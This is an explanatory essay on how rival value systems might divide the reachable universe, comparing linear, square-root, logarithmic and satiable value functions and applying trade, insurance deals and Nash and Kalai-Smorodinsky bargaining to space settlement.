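# Dividing the accessible universe among rival value systems when value is linear or concave in resources

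## What is being divided, and how linear and concave value differ

If a civilisation from Earth ever settles space, its people will probably disagree about what space is for. Some may want as many happy lives as matter and energy can support, others one good society around one sun, and others untouched wilderness. If each group gets only part of the cosmos, how well it does by its own standards depends on how fast it thinks value grows with resources. A small part is nearly as good as the whole for someone who wants one good society. But if someone thinks two galaxies of happy lives are exactly twice as good as one, they will value a hundredth of the cosmos at a hundredth of the whole.

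Value is linear if it is proportional to resources, and concave if each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. A faction is any person, group or AI system that controls resources and has its own view of how they should be used. Its share is the fraction of all reachable resources that it controls.

### The accessible universe

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so nothing sent from Earth today, not even light, will ever reach some galaxies. The accessible universe is everything within that limit. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls it the affectable universe and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years.

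The figure comes from an integral. Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t relative to its scale now. In a brief time dt, light crosses a distance dt (in units where its speed is 1), but that distance is only dt/a(t) at today's scale, because space has grown in the meantime. Adding up these rescaled distances from now to the infinite future gives R = ∫ dt/a(t). The total is finite because a(t) eventually grows exponentially. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion light years for the same integral.

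Ord calculates that there are about 17.5 billion galaxies within that radius, which he rounds to 20 billion because galaxy counts are uncertain. For stars, he gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³. *A Map of the Universe*, a 2005 astronomy paper, estimates about 2 × 10²¹, near the bottom of that range. MacAskill (2025) uses the middle figure, 10²², in *Better Futures*, a collection of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse.

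These figures are upper limits. Ships with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light would cover a tenth of the distance, and so reach a thousandth of the matter. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total; on Ord's figures, a wait of ten million years loses about 0.2%. Ord also sets aside the possibility that aliens get to some of these galaxies first, and he relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy keeps a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and it would be unclear what "one per cent of them" meant.

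### Four shapes of value

Here x is a faction's share of the accessible universe, and v(x) is how good the faction considers that share, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) follows the usual practice of defining the values in between by gambles. If v(0.01) = 0.1, the faction is indifferent between getting one per cent of the accessible universe for certain and a one-in-ten chance of getting all of it, with nothing otherwise. Some moral views treat certain pairs of outcomes as incomparable, so they have no such function and what follows does not apply to them.

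Four functions cover most of the ground:

- Linear: v(x) = x.
- Square root: v(x) = √x.
- Logarithmic in stars: v(x) = log(1 + Nx) / log(1 + N), where N = 10²² is the number of stars. Each tenfold increase in stars adds about the same amount of value.
- Satiable: v(x) = x(1 + k) / (x + k), where k is the half-value point, the share at which the faction already has half of all the value it could ever get. Here k = 10⁻²², or one star.

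If the accessible universe is divided equally among 100 factions, a million, or ten billion (somewhat more than the number of people alive), each faction gets the following fraction of its own maximum.

| | 100 factions | 1 million factions | 10 billion factions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding of each | 200 million galaxies | 20,000 galaxies | 2 galaxies |
| Linear | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Square root | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
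| Logarithmic | about 91% | about 73% | about 55% |
| Satiable | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Three of the four functions are concave, but they respond very differently to a smaller share. With the square root, cutting the share to a hundredth cuts value to a tenth, at every scale. A square-root faction with two galaxies keeps a far larger fraction of its possible value than a linear one does, but it still loses 99.999% of it. With the logarithm, each tenfold cut lowers value by about 4.5 percentage points, so serious losses take a great many cuts. The satiable faction loses roughly k/x of its value, which at two galaxies is one part in a trillion.

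Concavity alone therefore settles very little, because the outcome depends on whether the curve has flattened by the time a faction has its share. Suppose the satiable function's half-value point, k, is one per cent of the accessible universe instead of one star. The function is still concave and still has an upper limit, but now each of 100 factions gets about 50% of the maximum value, each of a million gets 0.01%, and each of ten billion gets about 10⁻⁸. Well below its half-value point, a satiable function is practically a straight line, and a faction on that stretch of the curve fares almost as badly as one with linear values.

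Errors in the astronomy have little effect on these results. The linear and square-root rows do not depend on the number of stars. The last logarithmic entry varies from 52% to 57% across Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, and falls to 47% if ships are slow and can reach only 10¹⁹ stars. The satiable row does not change in any of these cases.

### Who has which shape

Total utilitarianism, on which the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it, is the standard linear view. The amount each parcel of resources adds to the total doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer from this that an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value possible.

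Non-moral value can also be linear in resources. A July 2026 forum post, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, gives lifespan as an example. Extra floor space in a mansion soon adds little value, but the years of life that resources can provide increase almost in proportion to the resources. A person who values the billionth year less than the first still has concave value, however, so a further argument is needed to show that value grows in proportion to the number of years.

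Common-sense utopia, as Moorhouse and MacAskill call it, is at the other end. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, happy and free, on Earth or beyond it, with nature restored and very little suffering. They imagine a view on which this is at least halfway to the best that could happen. Such a society needs about one star, which is why k is set at one star.

Many people will have both linear and concave preferences. Suppose nine tenths of what someone cares about is satiable and one tenth is linear. Two galaxies then give her about 90% of her maximum, and almost all the value she could still gain comes from the linear part. MacAskill suspects that great wealth will push people towards whichever of their preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns.

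The case for satiable value, the view that value has an upper limit, starts from how extreme the linear view is. It implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia, and many people cannot accept that. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that an upper limit on value is harder to state than it looks. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, most of which lies far outside human reach and may contain many other civilisations, then everything people from Earth could ever do covers only a tiny stretch of the curve relating resources to value. A smooth curve is almost straight over so short a stretch, so the view becomes linear in practice.

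The bottom row of the table holds only if the limit applies to the difference that people from Earth make. A view of that kind can rank option A above option B even though B offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value in the universe, and a better chance of reaching some. This is a serious objection to satiable value as a theory of what is good. It is a weaker objection to satiable value as a prediction of what people will ask for, since someone who would be content with one solar system will be content with it even if her preferences rank options in this way.

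### What the simple division assumes

In the table, each faction gets value only from its own galaxies. For a linear faction, this assumption is too strict, but perhaps not by much. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably many times better than almost all others. If so, a neighbour with slightly different aims produces very little value by the linear faction's standards.

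In the table, there is also no faction that makes anything another faction thinks is bad. That is optimistic even if everyone means well. The online discussion of *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 proposal along these lines, gives the example of one person who sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and another who thinks life in a fully AI-managed environment is a kind of torture. Each would care what the other did with a galaxy. A faction might also deliberately make things that others think are bad, as a threat.

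Finally, galaxies differ in ways that some factions would care about, so treating resources as interchangeable is a simplification. Even at the speed of light, travellers need 30 billion years to reach half of the accessible galaxies and 60 billion to reach 90% of them. Anyone who goes more than halfway to the edge can never come back or get a message home, so a faction that wants its territory to stay in contact with Earth can use only about 2 billion galaxies. MacAskill mentions groups that want rocky planets in habitable zones, particularly beautiful regions, or the solar system itself, while others do not mind which resources they get or when. When factions' preferences differ in this way, splitting everything equally misses a chance for each to trade what it values less for what it values more.

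### Satisfied factions and good futures

The table records how well each faction does by its own view, which is a separate question from whether the future is good. Suppose ten billion satiable factions each get two galaxies and are almost perfectly content. If total utilitarianism is correct and none of them holds it, the future may lack nearly all the value those galaxies could have supported, even though no faction would object. A reader who doubts that there are moral facts can restate this worry by replacing "the correct view", as MacAskill suggests, with the preferences a person would have after some ideal process of reflection, which may differ greatly from what she asks for when the galaxies are divided.

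Moorhouse and MacAskill rate how good a future is, by a given view, on a scale where human extinction with no worthy successor is 0 and a "best feasible future" is 1. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which is close to what v(1) = 1 represents in the simple division. A mostly-great future is one worth more than 0.5. This threshold is convenient for comparing the four functions, but Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special importance to it, and going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%.

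If factions divide resources equally and each uses its share perfectly, there is a limit to how many there can be before none of them gets a mostly-great future by its own view. The limit is four for square-root factions, about a hundred billion for logarithmic ones, and about 10²² for satiable ones, with one star each. For linear factions it is two, because each gets exactly half and just misses. A linear faction with a small share can do better only if resources that others control also serve its ends. One way to achieve this is moral trade, an exchange after which each party thinks, by its own moral view, that the world is better or its duties are better met.

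## A satiable view keeps the Milky Way and a linear view takes the other galaxies

Suppose most people want something like common-sense utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as the accessible universe can hold. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the majority turn the Milky Way into its utopia and the total utilitarians settle every other accessible galaxy. Each group then gets a future very close to the best possible one by its own standards.

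The linear side gives up one galaxy in 20 billion, so it loses one part in 20 billion of its maximum value. The satiable side loses even less if it reaches half its maximum value with one star. An average galaxy holds about 500 billion stars (10²² stars divided among 20 billion galaxies), and with that many, the satiable side loses roughly one part in 500 billion of its maximum value.

Ord estimates that about three galaxies are lost for each year of delay. Total utilitarians who gave up the Milky Way would therefore lose about as much as if they set off four months late, and less than if they spent a year negotiating over it.

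### How much the satiable side needs

One galaxy is plenty for a faction with a half-value point of one star, but other concave views need more. A satiable faction reaches 99% of its maximum value with a share of x = 0.99k / (0.01 + k) (from setting v(x) = 0.99), and the linear side loses the same share.

| Half-value point | Holding that gives 99% of the maximum | Linear side's loss |
|---|---|---|
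| One star | 99 stars | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| One galaxy | 99 galaxies | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One million galaxies | about 98 million galaxies | 0.5% |
| 200 million galaxies (1% of the total) | 9.9 billion galaxies | 49.5% |

So the deal still works even if the estimate of the half-value point is very wrong. If a faction needs a million galaxies to reach half its maximum value, the linear side gives up only half a per cent. The logarithmic faction is also fairly easy to satisfy. It gets only 53% of its maximum from the Milky Way alone, but 1% of the accessible universe brings it to 91%.

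The satiable side may also care about what happens in the other galaxies, which is a harder problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways to count bad things, such as suffering, in a view with an upper limit. One subtracts bads from goods and applies the limit to the balance. The other applies the limiting curve to goods and bads separately, then subtracts. They think the separate method is more natural, but it makes the satiable side very hard to please. If goods and bads count symmetrically and one good star system is worth half the maximum, then one star system's worth of bads anywhere subtracts half the maximum. The total utilitarians would have to keep their territory free of what the satiable side considers bad, to within one part in 10²².

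Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the 2025 essay, describes a version of the deal in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. That suits environmentalists who care about living ecosystems, since lifeless galaxies have none. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note elsewhere that, on some environmentalist views, widespread settlement would itself be a catastrophe and most of the cosmos should be a permanent nature reserve. People who hold such a view will not be satisfied with a single galaxy.

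### Why a small minority can reach the deal

Suppose total utilitarians control only 1% of the accessible universe and people with common-sense ideals control the rest. Without a trade, the total utilitarians get 1% of their maximum value. If they can trade for everything except the Milky Way, they get almost 100%. Forethought's essay compares this to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but might still get most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have his money.

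The total utilitarians have to offer the majority something it wants in return for the other galaxies, but the least it could accept is tiny. The majority loses about two parts in a trillion of its maximum value by giving them up. Because the scale of value is defined by gambles, this loss is as bad for the majority as a two-in-a-trillion risk of losing everything. The majority therefore gains from the trade if what it receives makes its utopia safer by more than that. The total utilitarians could, for example, hand over their claims in the solar system or give the majority resources early enough to help people who are alive now. How much the majority would get above this minimum depends on bargaining power.

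A satiable minority can be satisfied even more easily. With a millionth of the accessible universe, it would have 20,000 galaxies, far more than it needs. If it wants to live near Earth, its galaxies may be too far away, but a linear faction would gladly trade it one nearby galaxy for two distant ones.

All this assumes the majority would rather sell than forbid. Forethought warns that under majority rule, voters may ban things that matter little to them and a great deal to a minority. MacAskill's example is that most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which by a hedonist's standards may be among the best goods money can buy. A minority view also needs a supporter with resources, and it may have none if a handful of people hold all the power. But some current obstacles to trade may shrink. Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and find many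 more deals that benefit both sides.

### Trading before anyone knows how much there is

The two sides can also trade before they know how much there is to divide. They can agree that if resources turn out to be scarce, the satiable side takes most of them, and if resources turn out to be abundant, the linear side does.

Wei Dai described a deal of this kind in a 2014 LessWrong post, *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* ("Astronomical waste" is the value lost by leaving the resources of space unused.) Dai imagines a total utilitarian and an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. Both think it equally likely that the universe can support a large amount of computation or an unimaginably larger amount. They agree that in the poorer universe the utilitarian will give the egoist his entire million dollars, and in the richer one the egoist will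 pay the utilitarian $100,000. The utilitarian is happy with these terms, though they look lopsided, because nearly everything he cares about is at stake in the richer universe.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that two galaxies are accessible and a 50% chance that 2,000 are. Two factions have equal claims. The linear faction's value is proportional to the number of galaxies it gets. The satiable faction gets g/(g + 1) of its maximum value from g galaxies, so one galaxy gives it half. They agree that the satiable faction will take both galaxies if two are accessible, but only 100 if 2,000 are.

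| | Galaxies in the small world | Galaxies in the large world | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no deal | 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 galaxies |
| Linear, with deal | 0 | 1,900 | 950 galaxies |
| Satiable, no deal | 1 | 1,000 | 75% of maximum |
| Satiable, with deal | 2 | 100 | 83% of maximum |

Both factions gain, but only if they sign the contract before they learn whether they are in the small world. If they are, the linear faction gets nothing from the contract and has no reason to give up its galaxy, so the contract has to be binding.

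The linear faction must also care about the number of galaxies it gets, not its fraction of whatever exists. If it cared about the fraction, the deal would lower its expected value from 0.5 to 0.475. The satiable faction gains only if the small world would leave it with too little. With a half-value point of one star, it would be content with one galaxy, and the deal would be worthwhile only as insurance against something like a failure to settle more than a few stars.

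Dai was mainly interested in a single person who is unsure which moral view is right. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Delegates for linear theories would have traded away their influence in small universes for more influence in large ones. Current cosmology suggests that this universe is, in the relevant sense, small. Dai asked whether those delegates should now give way, as if they had made that trade.

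In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may have various reasons to reject this argument. One reason is that nobody made the deal. Factions that write real contracts avoid this problem, and they can still bet on many open questions, such as how fast ships can travel and whether aliens already occupy the distant galaxies.

### Rich people run out of concave wants

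MacAskill thinks trade between different moral views is the most likely way to get close to a near-best future. But he estimates that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, is only 5–10% of that of the best feasible future. His estimate is low partly because many groups may come to value resources linearly, which would leave no one with satiable values to trade with.

Wealth could bring this about, because a very rich person soon has all the food, shelter and comfort she can use, and spends further money on something she still wants more of. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models a person who gets √x units of value from x dollars of basic goods, and 0.025y from y dollars spent on something she values linearly, such as simulated copies of herself. (The model has a further term for a good that everyone values, but it makes no difference to someone acting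 alone.) One more dollar of basic goods adds 1/(2√x), which falls below the 0.025 she gets from a dollar spent on copies once x passes 400. She therefore spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on copies, whether she has $10,000 or $100 trillion.

The argument depends on people having some linear want, moral or not. MacAskill mentions people who might collect galaxies like stamps, and the 2025 essay adds shrines to oneself and galactic-scale art meant to outdo a rival's.

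It also depends on people spending each dollar where it adds the most value, and the evidence for that is poor. Forethought points out that people today behave more as if they set aside a fixed fraction of their money for each kind of good. They rarely give much more to charity after learning that it achieves more than they had thought. If they treat galaxies the same way, getting richer will not shift their spending towards linear wants.

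Forethought estimates that billionaires have $16 trillion between them, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence that wealth doesn't make people altruistic. We can infer little from it about whether wealth makes people's preferences linear in resources, since the other 94% could be serving either linear or concave preferences.

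A defender of the deal can answer that a rich person's concave wants stay satisfied whatever else she comes to want. This answer is weaker the larger the linear part of her wants. Someone whose wants are nine tenths satiable still does well with a couple of galaxies. But the person in the model is effectively a linear faction, because she gets only 260 units of value from her $10,000. If $100 trillion is all the wealth there is, her maximum is 2.5 trillion units, so she has about one ten-billionth of it.

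She would also stake everything she owns on a one-in-nine-billion chance of owning the world. Hardly anyone would take that bet now, which is a reason to doubt that people's linear wants are as strong as they are in the model. This isn't conclusive, because people may gamble more freely with surplus galaxies than with the resources they need to live.

If stamp collectors and shrine builders also have linear preferences, total utilitarians have to share the other 20 billion galaxies with them. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. So if one person in 1,000 is an altruist of the relevant kind, one in 100 of the linear group will be. If everyone in that group has equal holdings, those altruists start with 1% of the galaxies that the deal sets aside for linear views.

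One remedy is to bargain early. The same essay argues that people whose wants are partly concave and partly linear would get most of what they want from a bargain struck now, because goods with steeply diminishing returns still matter a great deal to them. After they become very rich, only their linear wants are left to bargain over, and those take a lot of resources to satisfy. An early bargain would favour people whose values are already linear over those whose values become linear later.

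### Satiable owners sell their surplus

People with linear views could also come to own most resources without anyone's preferences changing, because satiable owners have good reasons to trade theirs away, one of which is risk. Suppose ten distant galaxies come as a block, and there is an 80% chance that aliens already hold all ten. A linear faction values the block at two galaxies, so it would trade one safe galaxy near Earth for it. A satiable faction that owns only the block would much rather have the safe galaxy than a 20% chance of ten. Forethought expects people with concave preferences to trade away most of their resources in deals like this.

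Patience has a similar effect. People who care as much about the distant future as about the present will save more and may eventually own most of the wealth. Forethought notes that this would take a long time, and that people might settle the important questions of ownership before saving has much effect. A sale is quicker, because an impatient owner can trade distant galaxies right away for something she can enjoy now.

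This is a weak objection to the deal, because the deal consists of such sales. A satiable faction that sells 19,999 of its 20,000 galaxies keeps all but one part in 500 billion of its maximum value. If it has sold freely and kept what it needs, linear views owning nearly everything else does not make it worse off.

The sale still carries risks for the seller. A faction with one galaxy among neighbours who own 20 billion depends on those neighbours to keep their word. It will also find it hard to buy anything back, which matters if it has misjudged its half-value point. If that point is a thousand galaxies rather than one star, a faction that kept a single galaxy has about 0.1% of its maximum value, down from about 95% before the sale.

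### A limit on the value of the whole universe

People with common-sense ideals might also find that their moral view is linear in practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this of views that put an upper limit on the value of the whole universe.

The logarithmic faction gets 53% of its maximum from the Milky Way. Suppose it applies the logarithm to all the goodness in the universe, and that other civilisations have already created 19 times as much as people from Earth ever could. The Milky Way then gives the faction about one part in 20 billion of the difference it could make. Half of the accessible universe gives it log(19.5/19) / log(20/19), or 50.6%, of that difference, compared with 50% for a linear view. There is room for these other civilisations because, as Ord calculates, less than 5% of the galaxies now observable are within reach, and he reports strong evidence that the whole universe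 is much larger than the part anyone can see.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove results of this kind for a range of moral theories. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone in them, is the easiest to follow. Suppose a background population of size Z, with average welfare z, will exist whatever people from Earth do. Adding n people with average welfare w then raises the overall average by

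(w − z) × n / (n + Z).

As n grows, this gain follows the same curve as the satiable function, with its half-value point at n = Z. If Z is far larger than n can ever be, the denominator hardly changes, so the gain is roughly proportional to n(w − z). The average utilitarian then behaves like someone with a linear view who sums each person's wellbeing minus z.

Whether average utilitarians value galaxies linearly therefore depends on how large Z is. Tarsney and Thomas argue that Z is at least much larger than the present human population, since it includes all the animals that have ever lived. That is enough to make average utilitarians care much more about preventing human extinction, but not enough to make them value galaxies linearly, because Z would have to be large compared with the number of people who might one day live in those galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas quote an estimate from Bostrom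 that a civilisation spread across the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each.

If a few quintillion insects are alive at a time, with a new generation every year for 400 million years, about 10²⁷ have lived so far. With that background population and no aliens, an average utilitarian gets half the maximum value from around 200,000 galaxies and 99% from a thousandth of the accessible universe. Such a faction can still take part in the deal, which leaves the linear side about 0.1% worse off. Only a very large population of aliens would make the average utilitarian's value linear in resources.

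A defender of the deal could reply that people who want one good society may go on wanting it whether or not a tidy theory supports them. This is safer than replying that people should ignore distant aliens when they make decisions. Tarsney and Thomas reject that claim, and a view that counts only the difference people from Earth make can rank options in the strange way that Moorhouse and MacAskill object to.

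Another argument for linearity doesn't depend on aliens. Forethought cites a result by the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson about theories of population ethics that satisfy some standard technical axioms. Among these, only theories that are linear in population size, at a given level of wellbeing, make the value of doing good here independent of how much good there is in distant galaxies or was in the distant past. Someone who finds this independence compelling has a reason to adopt a linear view, though they could instead give up the independence if they cannot accept the linear view's extreme gambles.

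Nobody knows how many people would change their minds after hearing such arguments, so satiable factions have a reason not to sell too soon. If a faction sells 19,999 of its 20,000 galaxies and then becomes linear, it has given up 99.995% of what it could have had by its new standards. The faction could keep some galaxies in reserve, or sell them with a right to buy them back, but linear buyers would charge a lot for that right.

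## Two factions bargain over shares instead of fighting for everything

The trades described so far assume that each faction already owns galaxies. Nobody owns any yet, and a faction might prefer to try for all of them by going to war, winning an election that decides everything, or racing to settle space first.

Suppose two equally strong factions hold such a contest. The winner takes whatever is left, the loser gets nothing, and the contest destroys 10% of the accessible universe. Each faction then has an even chance of getting 90%. The smallest share x it would accept instead is the one it values exactly as highly as that gamble, so v(x) = ½ v(0.9). This gives:

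- Linear: x = ½ × 0.9, or 45%.
- Square root: √x = ½√0.9, or about 0.474, so x = 22.5%.
- Logarithmic: about 95 billion stars, a fifth of an average galaxy.
- Satiable: about one star, because 90% of the universe gives it practically its whole maximum, and one star gives it half.

Two linear factions can therefore agree on any division between 45:55 and 55:45. If one faction instead has square-root values, it will accept any share of at least 22.5%, and the linear faction will concede up to 55%. If one faction is satiable, its share can be anywhere from one star to 55% of everything.

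A better chance of winning raises these minimums by different amounts. With a 90% chance, a linear faction insists on 81%, a square-root faction on about 73%, and a satiable faction on nine stars.

The 10% figure is only an illustration and may be high. On Ord's figures, a war whose only damage was to delay settlement by ten million years would put 0.2% of the resources out of reach. If the contest destroys nothing, a linear faction is indifferent between a share p and a chance p of everything, since both are worth p to it. Two evenly matched linear factions can then both accept only one division, half each, and neither prefers it to tossing a coin for the whole universe. A square-root faction would still take a quarter rather than toss the coin, and a satiable one would still take a star. So if either side has concave values, the factions can gain from a bargain even when the contest destroys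 nothing, whereas two linear factions gain only by avoiding damage.

Some factions may like gambles more than linear ones do. Forethought allows for convex preferences, under which each additional unit of resources adds more value than the one before. A faction with v(x) = x² values the contest at 0.405, so it would need at least 63.6% of the universe to agree to a split instead. Two such factions cannot both get that share, but they can still avoid the damage of a contest by tossing a coin for the whole universe, which is worth 0.5 to each.

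### Why factions might fight anyway

The same reasoning is familiar from the study of war. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that under very broad conditions there is a peaceful bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting, because fighting is risky and harms both. Many scholars had held that rational leaders sometimes fight because no such bargain exists. In the simplest version of Fearon's argument, two linear parties fight over a prize worth 1, the first wins with probability p, and they lose c₁ and c₂ by fighting, whoever wins. Compared with fighting, both then prefer any division that gives the first party between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Aversion to risk widens the range.

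Patel (1999), summarising Fearon's article, gives two reasons why wars happen. Each side may know things the other does not about its own strength or resolve, and have a motive to exaggerate that strength or resolve. Or the sides may find a good bargain but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

Exaggeration and overconfidence can prevent a deal between two linear factions. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning the contest above, each demands at least 54% of the universe, and no division satisfies both. A satiable faction that is 99% sure of winning would accept just 99 stars. A linear opponent that is certain of winning would still accept 90% of the universe, because the contest would destroy the other 10%. That leaves two billion galaxies for the satiable faction, so mistakes about strength seem very unlikely to stop these two from reaching a deal.

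Trust is a harder problem for linear factions. Suppose one faction is getting stronger and will soon have an 80% chance of winning. It will then refuse any deal that gives it less than 72%, so its rival can get at most 28%. If the rival is linear, fighting now is worth 45% to it, and it will attack unless the stronger faction can commit to not using its future strength. A satiable rival would be content with 28%, or even a ten-billionth of that. But it would also do better to fight now if it expected to end up with less than one star, so it still needs a promise it can rely on.

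### Three rules for choosing a division

There is usually a range of deals that both sides prefer to a contest. When one faction is linear and the other is satiable, that range covers more than half of the universe. Economists have proposed several rules for picking one deal from such a range. The three below are easiest to compare if each faction gets nothing when talks fail, which makes the disagreement point zero for both.

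The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. John Nash showed in 1950 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, state them roughly as follows:

- Multiplying one side's values by a positive number doesn't change the result.
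- No other feasible deal is better for one side and at least as good for the other.
- Parties with the same values and the same disagreement point do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

For a given total, the product of the two sides' gains is largest when the gains are equal. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a deal that gives each side a gain of 4 has a product of 16, so it beats a deal that gives them gains of 2 and 6, which has a product of 12.

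The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops the last condition. It is the efficient deal in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other got no more than its own disagreement value.

The third rule simply puts each faction's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and maximises their sum.

When a linear faction bargains with a square-root faction and the square-root faction gets a share y, their values are 1 − y and √y. The product (1 − y)√y is largest at y = 1/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires 1 − y = √y, which gives y ≈ 0.382. The sum 1 − y + √y is largest at y = 1/4, where 1/(2√y) = 1, so a small transfer of resources adds as much value to one side as it takes from the other.

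With other curves, the share that goes to the linear faction's opponent is as follows.

| Opponent's values | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 50% | Any division |
| Square root | 33.3% | 38.2% | 25% |
| Logarithmic | 2.1% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| Satiable | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Under all three rules, the satiable faction's share y satisfies y² + 2ky − k = 0, so y is very close to √k when k is tiny. If k is one star, or 10⁻²² of the universe, the faction gets a 10⁻¹¹ share, which is 10¹¹ stars. That is a fifth of what it would get by keeping the Milky Way, but both factions are within one part in 100 billion of complete satisfaction.

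The rules agree here because the satiable curve makes the possible deals symmetric. If one deal gives the linear faction 90% of its maximum value and the satiable faction some other percentage, another deal can swap those percentages. Any rule that treats the factions alike will therefore pick the deal that gives both the same percentage. The rules still agree if the half-value point is much higher. If it is 1% of the accessible universe, all three rules give the satiable faction about 9% of the accessible universe, and each faction gets 91% of its maximum value.

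The choice of rule matters more for the square-root faction, and it is not obvious which rule it should accept. Suppose it could never use more than half of the universe. The Nash solution still gives it a third, because this limit only rules out options that the parties would not have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution cuts its share from 38.2% to 26.8%, because the most it could hope for has fallen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, mention an old argument for this sort of rule, that what a party can fairly expect depends on the best it could have got. Finding out what people actually regard as a fair compromise would take experiments.

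### The more cautious side gets less

A square-root faction gets less than half under all of these rules. This is an instance of a general result that the economists Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler published in 1981. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* cites them for the point that more risk-averse bargainers do worse. Gambles define the value curves used here, so having more concave values is the same as being more averse to risk in resources.

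A more cautious faction gets a smaller share in bargaining. Suppose the factions start from an even split, and each considers holding out for 51% at some risk that talks collapse and both get nothing. The linear faction's value would rise from 0.50 to 0.51, so it would accept a risk of up to 2%. The square-root faction's value would rise only from 0.707 to 0.714, so it would accept a risk of up to 1%. The linear faction can therefore push harder, and the other has reason to concede. At the Nash solution, the linear faction gets two thirds and the square-root faction gets one third, and both would accept the same risk of collapse, about 1.5%, for another hundredth of the universe.

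A satiable faction is in an even weaker position. If it holds one galaxy, it would accept at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of the bargaining collapsing to get a second. The linear faction would accept a one-in-20-billion chance, 50 times as high, to keep that galaxy. But the satiable faction loses little by conceding. The Nash solution gives it billions fewer galaxies than an even split would, which lowers the value it gets by only one part in 100 billion of its maximum.

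The factions that should worry about bargaining are those with moderately concave values, because they are cautious enough to lose a lot of resources and still care about the loss. If a faction's values follow the curve xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, the Nash solution gives it a share of a/(1 + a) against a linear opponent. With a square-root curve (a = ½), the faction gets one third of the resources and 58% of its maximum value, compared with 71% under an even split. With a fourth-root curve (a = ¼), it gets one fifth of the resources and 67% of its maximum value, compared with 84% under an even split.

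Risk-averse factions therefore have a motive to hide their caution. A square-root faction that pretends to be linear gets half of the universe under the Nash solution. A satiable faction could tell the same lie, but it would gain almost nothing, while the linear faction would lose half of the universe.

### What each side gets if talks fail

So far, both sides got nothing if talks failed. In practice, a faction that walks out may still have a chance of winning a contest, or may already own some resources. Here are the Nash shares again for four disagreement points. The opponent's value is always linear in resources, and contests still destroy 10% of resources.

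| Faction's values | Both get nothing | Even contest | Contest the faction has a 20% chance of winning | Each side already owns half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| Square root | 33.3% | 37.8% | 14.1% | 50% |
| Satiable | 100 billion stars | 105 billion stars | 59 billion stars | 50% |

The linear faction's share depends almost entirely on its power. If it had a 20% chance of winning, it could expect 18% of the universe from fighting, and bargaining gives it that plus half of the 10% saved by not fighting. When the satiable faction's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%, it loses about two fifths of its stars but is barely worse off. Even with a 1% chance, it would get 33 billion stars. A faction has nothing to bargain with only if it can neither win nor do damage.

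The last column is different because ownership gives a faction a guaranteed share instead of a gamble, so its aversion to risk no longer weakens its position. The square-root faction keeps its half, and so does the satiable one, which would have accepted a fraction of a galaxy if the alternative had been a fight. The linear faction can still get nearly all of the satiable faction's half by giving little in return, but it needs something to offer. Linear factions therefore have a reason to prefer bargaining before anyone has secure property, while factions with concave values have a reason to want their ownership recognised first.

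### How to compare one faction's values with another's

The square-root faction's 1/4 share under the largest-sum rule depends on measuring both factions' values on a scale from 0 to 1. Its share drops to 1/16 if the linear faction's values count double, and rises to the whole universe if its own values count double. Neither change affects the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, so they are easier to use between factions that have no common unit of value.

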